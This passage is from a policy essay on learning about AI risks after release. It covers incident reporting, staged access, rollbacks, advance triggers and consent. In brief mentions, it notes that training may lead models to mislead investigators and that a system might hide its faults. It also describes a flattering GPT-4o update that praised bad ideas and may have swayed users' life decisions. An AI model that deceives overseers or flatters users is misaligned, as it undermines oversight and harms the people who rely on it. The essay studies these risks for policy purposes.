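Since then, Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and a third version of its main policy in February 2026, and the scores reflect neither. A bigger change is that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and New York will do the same from January. This should make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company could be fined for missing a quarterly search for new kinds of risk only if its framework had promised one. Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring every large developer to describe such a search.

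### The case for wider reporting

Matias and Zhang argue that New York should collect reports on far more than the largest models. A threshold based on computing power is a poor guide to an agent's danger, which also depends on how independently it acts, which tools it can use and where. They cite a University of Toronto experiment from June 2026, in which AI models that anyone can download powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. The experiment shows that a model far below the threshold can still be dangerous. Meta's agent system Muse, meanwhile, passed four million users within weeks of its September launch.

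Independent investigation matters because companies have reasons not to look for problems. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its product closely will have more to report than one that does not. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to be easy and investigators to disclose conflicts of interest. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. This means investigators would need logs of what a model did as well as its own explanation.

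Williams and Scurrell make a similar case from medicine. Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss effects that appear later or in different groups of people. Only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the American drug regulator have a plan for such monitoring, according to a study they cite. They would also organise the evidence by users' stage of life. This would help with the insomnia example, where the effect of having young users could be mistaken for a fault in the product.

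Cost is a serious objection. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users filed a report each week, that would be 8,000 reports. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time staff for one product. DIGIT announced its first full-time employee in September 2026. Large developers will pay for its work, so the state could afford to expand it, but no office is likely to read everything. Staff could read every report of death or serious injury and a random sample of the others, and use software to count symptoms in the rest.

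Wider reporting would also bring in mistaken, malicious and chatbot-written reports. Unreliable reports do less damage in a system built to find patterns than in one that investigates each case. If false reports of insomnia are equally common for every product, they pull the ratio towards 1, which hides weak signals but doesn't create false ones. A campaign against one company is more dangerous because it could produce a convincing false signal. Analysts would need to check for bursts of similar text and contact some of the people who reported.

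Confidentiality is the hardest problem, since reports can contain trade secrets, security flaws or someone's account of a suicidal crisis. New York exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law, and from 2028 DIGIT will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. These measures protect companies and may encourage them to be frank. But if the summary combines all products, outsiders cannot tell from it whether one product is unusual. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help officials see patterns across states, but independent researchers would still not see the reports.

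Researchers can look for a signal without seeing the reports themselves, because the proportional reporting ratio uses only four counts, none of which reveals a conversation or a trade secret. DIGIT could publish a table of report counts by product and type of harm, leaving out any cell with fewer than, say, five reports. Companies would object that journalists might treat the table as a ranking of dangerous products. That is a real risk, because popular products attract more reports. The American drug regulator publishes its side-effect reports anyway, with a warning that they do not prove a drug caused the harm.

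## Releasing systems in order to learn their risks

Usage data, surveys and incident reports come after release, so a developer that relies on them is partly using the public to find out what its system does. For some risks, such as those that emerge only from use by many people and gradual dependence on a chatbot, developers have no good alternative. Release is easier to defend as a way of learning if someone can notice the harm and stop it before it becomes permanent.

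### Two dilemmas about timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody knows its effects. Collingridge recalled a Royal Commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time a technology's effects are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

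*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* cites OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Although a developer can still replace a model overnight, users will keep the habits they have formed around it. For example, an accountant who stopped checking invoices two years ago will not regain the skill when the software changes.

Collingridge's dilemma on its own seems to favour acting early, while control is still easy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too soon and waiting too long for proof. It is a reminder that early rules can also become hard to change.

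### The case for gradual release

OpenAI releases its systems gradually, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it first held back its GPT-2 model in 2019. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It also says that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner.

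The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3, which it first opened to outside developers in a private trial in June 2020. Its staff had worried most about influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread political disinformation. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these misuses and had not expected others to be so common. Its examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

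One of OpenAI's safeguards also turned out to address the wrong problem. The company capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study with a few customers then showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. A regulation imposing the cap in 2020 would have been a good example of the evidence dilemma.

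These cases show that real use can correct a developer's expectations. Learning was easy in these cases because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, could see the offending text, and could stop the people responsible. In the 2022 post, OpenAI asks what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. Slow harm to users is an obvious candidate.

Supporters of gradual release also disagree about who has to prove what. Miles Brundage, the first author listed on the 2022 post, has since left OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that the company's newer account rewrites this history and favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The 2022 approach included risk analysis before release, small groups of early users and pilots of risky applications. However, OpenAI says in the newer post that if a model's risks became unacceptable,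 it might limit access to trusted users, or release things the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

### Mines that nobody can detect yet

The strongest opposition comes from writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of five companies in 2025. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a sensible walker avoids the mines she can detect and tries to improve her detector, but also needs a way to avoid the mines it still misses. They find that the frameworks deal best with known risks and do almost nothing about undetectable ones.

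Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. In the same policy, the company promised to make a compelling case that none of the threats it had left untested posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that persuasion was an obvious counterexample.

They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the part from unknown sources, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. That total is hard to estimate. Even nuclear analysts generally do not quantify the risk of accidents they have not imagined, and an AI company's figure would be little more than a guess. A more modest request would be that companies state how much margin they leave for risks they have missed. Companies have since revised several of these frameworks, but SaferAI's assessment in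 December 2025 still found almost no commitments to search for unknown risks.

MIRI also argues that some failures leave nobody to learn from them. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* says that scientific honour does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. It also disputes that continuous progress leaves time to learn. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. Progress can be smooth and still be too fast for trial and error, a concern that Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises.

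*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that controllers lost contact with three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked vapour into the fuel lines during the 11-month flight, and that the vapour exploded when the engine restarted. The fault became dangerous only after months in zero gravity. Engineers could apply the lesson to later probes, but after human extinction there would be no later attempt.

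According to a comment on *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has replied that this argument often mixes up the claim that people must succeed at the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. Joe Carlsmith separates the same claims in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect years of smaller failures to teach developers a great deal.

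The disagreement is therefore about how closely small failures resemble a catastrophic one. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a hidden threshold beyond which everything is lost. But people have studied only failures they survived, and that would be true whether or not such a threshold existed. OpenAI learned much more from ChatGPT's flattery about the next chatbot than about a system capable of hiding its faults, and the company accepts that lessons from earlier models may not carry over.

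### Resilience before prediction

A third group would put less effort into forecasting harm and more into surviving it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on AI catastrophe. There is no record of similar events, like the accident records insurers use to price car insurance, and no precise model, like the rules that let a poker player calculate odds. The essay recommends policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions prove wrong, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for public services.

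Collingridge similarly advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For example, a court that adopts an AI tool to sort its cases could keep enough trained clerks to work without it. This would cost money every year and would look like waste most of the time.

Computer security is the best evidence that resilience can work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded with safer browsers, faster fixes and payments for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws at superhuman scale have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them heavily. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

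AI can also weaken these defences, as the end of curl's bug bounty showed. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government is bad at providing these.

David Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, objects that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true of efforts to recover after a catastrophe, but resilience can also make a catastrophe less likely. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder an attacker whichever AI model had helped. The speed of AI progress is a harder objection to answer. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself so fast that past experience stops being a guide. In November 2026 the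 group said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, which is too soon for most governments to rebuild their defences.

### When learning by release can work

All three groups could agree on a condition that learning by release has to meet. Measuring from the day of release, let T_d be the time until somebody detects the problem, T_r the further time needed to stop it, and T_h the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Learning by release works only if:

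T_d + T_r < T_h

The table applies the condition to four cases. Apart from the GPT-4o dates, the times are rough judgements.

| Case | Time to detect | Time to respond | Time to irreversible harm | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 3 days | 2 days | Weeks for most users, perhaps hours for a few | For most users |
| Emotional reliance | Months or years | Months | Unknown, perhaps months | Probably not without better monitoring |
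| Open-weight model with a harmful skill | Days to years | No recall is possible | Depends on the skill | Only if other defences can adapt in time |
| Catastrophic misuse | Perhaps not until the attack | Days or weeks | Hours or days | No |

OpenAI finished rolling back the GPT-4o update about five days after the rollout began. ChatGPT's praise for bad business ideas would have permanently changed few people's lives in that time, but it had so many users that some may have stopped taking medication or ended a marriage on its advice. A model can meet the condition for one kind of harm but not another, so the condition has to hold for each kind separately.

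**Emotional reliance.** ChatGPT had been public for almost three years when OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users seemed heavily attached to it. By then the company had improved its scores with an updated model, released about two months after GPT-5. Detecting the problem took much longer than responding to it. Regular surveys of volunteers could speed up detection, since a person's sleep and friendships can change before any crisis. But replacing the model does not restore lost friendships, and it may distress people who are attached to the model. Nobody yet knows how many dependent users recover, so T_h is largely a guess.

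A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the people who defend against misuse have to respond instead. Email companies can adapt their filters to a new kind of spam within days, so they may be able to respond in time. A hospital with old equipment might need years to protect itself from a better hacking tool. Developers can gain time by offering a model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights later. This shows how people use the model with its safeguards in place, but not what they will do after removing them. OpenAI says that anyone planning to share weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model.

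If a model helped someone spread a disease, the first clear evidence might be people falling ill, so developers have to learn about catastrophic misuse from earlier signs, such as blocked requests and supervised tests. Several companies relied on such signs in 2025 when they added safeguards to stop their models from helping with biological weapons.

### What starting small can achieve

Staged access means giving a system to a few people first and adding more people as evidence accumulates. A simple model shows the benefit. Suppose N people have access, and each has a chance h per day of starting down a path to irreversible harm. The harm takes L days to become visible, and the company acts once it has seen k cases.

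After t days, Nht people have started down the path, but the company can see only the Nh(t − L) whose harm has become visible. It reaches k cases when:

T_d = L + k/(Nh)

By the time it has responded, the number of people harmed is:

Nh(T_d + T_r) = k + Nh(L + T_r)

In this invented example, h is one in 10 million, L is 60 days, k is 20 cases and T_r is 5 days.

| | Release to 500 million people | Release to 5 million first |
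|---|---|---|
| New cases a day | 50 | 0.5 |
| Time to detect | About 60 days | 100 days |
| People harmed before the fix | 3,270 | About 53 |

Releasing the system to 1% of users first delays detection by 40 days but prevents more than 98% of the harm. Most of this benefit comes from the 60 days when the damage builds up unnoticed. When a fault is visible immediately, a staged release helps mainly by limiting how many people the company harms while it responds.

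The first term, k, does not depend on N, so the company has to see k cases before it acts, however small the release. This may be tolerable if each case is a bad business decision. In terms of k, MIRI's objection is that even k = 1 is too many if a single case is a pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that the company recognises the cases it sees. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group of users before launch, but it measured whether they liked the model and found that they did. A release to 1% of users worldwide would also miss aggregate risks such as overloaded courts, because the users would be too scattered to overload any one court. To study such a risk, a developer could instead open the system to everyone in one district and compare its courts with those in neighbouring districts.

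Evidence that staged access works is mixed. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* describes an early trial, in which OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly capable versions. The stages gave outsiders time to look for misuse, but could not show whether caution had prevented any. The GPT-3 pilot is better evidence because it changed a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved its safeguards before restoring access.

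Releasing hacking tools in stages can give defenders a head start. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a powerful new model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with additional safeguards. Two months is long enough to fix a browser, but schools and power grids often need longer to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan consider efforts like Glasswing important but insufficient, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

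### Rollbacks and triggers agreed in advance

A rollback plan needs a version that is known to be safe. OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update was quick, but the version it restored was also too flattering. A company could avoid this by naming a safe version before each launch and testing that it still runs. It would also have to accept beforehand that users may lose features they like.

A company can make that kind of decision in advance by setting triggers. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that existing company policies base triggers on the company's own tests but seldom on what happens outside the company. For emotional reliance, an outside trigger might be: "If the share of volunteers who stop seeing friends is 2 percentage points higher with the new model than with the old one, we will switch off late-night notifications within a week."

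Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps, such as two bodies that each expect the other to warn hospitals. A company could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its own plan were met.

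Other fields have used similar arrangements for decades. The International Health Regulations, for instance, require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. These rules speed up warnings but do not guarantee action. Chatham House argues that commitments made in advance would let states move quickly in an AI emergency, but notes that using them would still depend on political will at the time.

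AI companies have acted on some triggers, including those for biological weapons in 2025, but have loosened others. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped an early promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. Mengesha adds that the company's policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without them. Such changes may be justified, since one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. But if a company can rewrite a trigger under pressure, the trigger offers the least protection when it is most needed. A regulator or an independent board could hold that power instead.

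### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

Companies and their critics are unlikely to agree on how probable each harm is. Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan without that agreement. As Mengesha explains, analysts test each plan against hundreds of plausible futures and look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them. This example uses only three futures and invented scores that combine harm with lost benefits, so lower scores are better.

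| Release plan | Model is harmless | Model causes slow dependence | Model could help with a severe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1% of users first | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 1% first, with strict limits on biology | 8 | 18 | 20 |

One common way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between a plan's score and the best score in the same future. The largest regret is 80 for the first plan (100 − 20), 50 for the second (70 − 20) and 8 for the third (8 − 0). The third plan's score is always within 8 of the best, so someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely might still accept that small difference for protection against one.

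Analysts then look for assumptions that would change the answer. If attackers could easily bypass the limits on biology, the third plan's last score might rise to 73, which would make it worse than the second plan in every future. The developer should therefore spend its testing time checking whether the limits hold, and if it plans to publish the weights, it should assume they will fail.

The method has a longer record in water planning. American officials used it in a 2012 study of the Colorado River basin, where nobody could agree on future rainfall or demand, and it helped them find which conditions would cause shortages. The study is evidence that the method can organise a dispute, but it does not show that the resulting decisions were better, which may take decades to judge. There is even less evidence for the method's use in AI. The method also covers only the futures that somebody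 thought to include, so it has the same weakness as a list of risks. Its main protection against surprises is that it tends to favour plans that people can change later.

### Consent from people who are not users

In a medical trial, researchers tell volunteers about the known risks and let them leave. People who use a new chatbot seldom get such an explanation, and those in an A/B test may not know that they are in one. OpenAI's plan for early trials with volunteers is an improvement, but most recorded generative AI incidents harmed people who were not using the system. Signing up volunteers does not inform non-users or get their consent, even though they can be harmed, as when a chatbot's user accuses a colleague of a conspiracy.

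MIRI accuses AI companies of gambling with humanity's survival without humanity's knowledge or consent. Kolt (2024) gives an economic reason to expect them to take too much risk. They are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. A company keeps most of the benefit of what it learns from a release, though the release may harm other people.

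Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable because one objector could block any new product. People accept many risks from strangers, such as traffic accidents, without formally agreeing to them, partly because elected governments set the rules and drivers must carry insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The same principle should apply to a company that exposes people to a serious risk on the basis of its own optimistic forecast.

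An institution can agree to a pilot when the individuals it would affect cannot. A company with a new tool for drafting lawsuits could first offer it in a district whose court had agreed to take part. The company could pay for extra clerks, and the court could have the power to end the pilot if its backlog passed an agreed limit. Other litigants in the district would still not have agreed, but a public body answerable to them would have.
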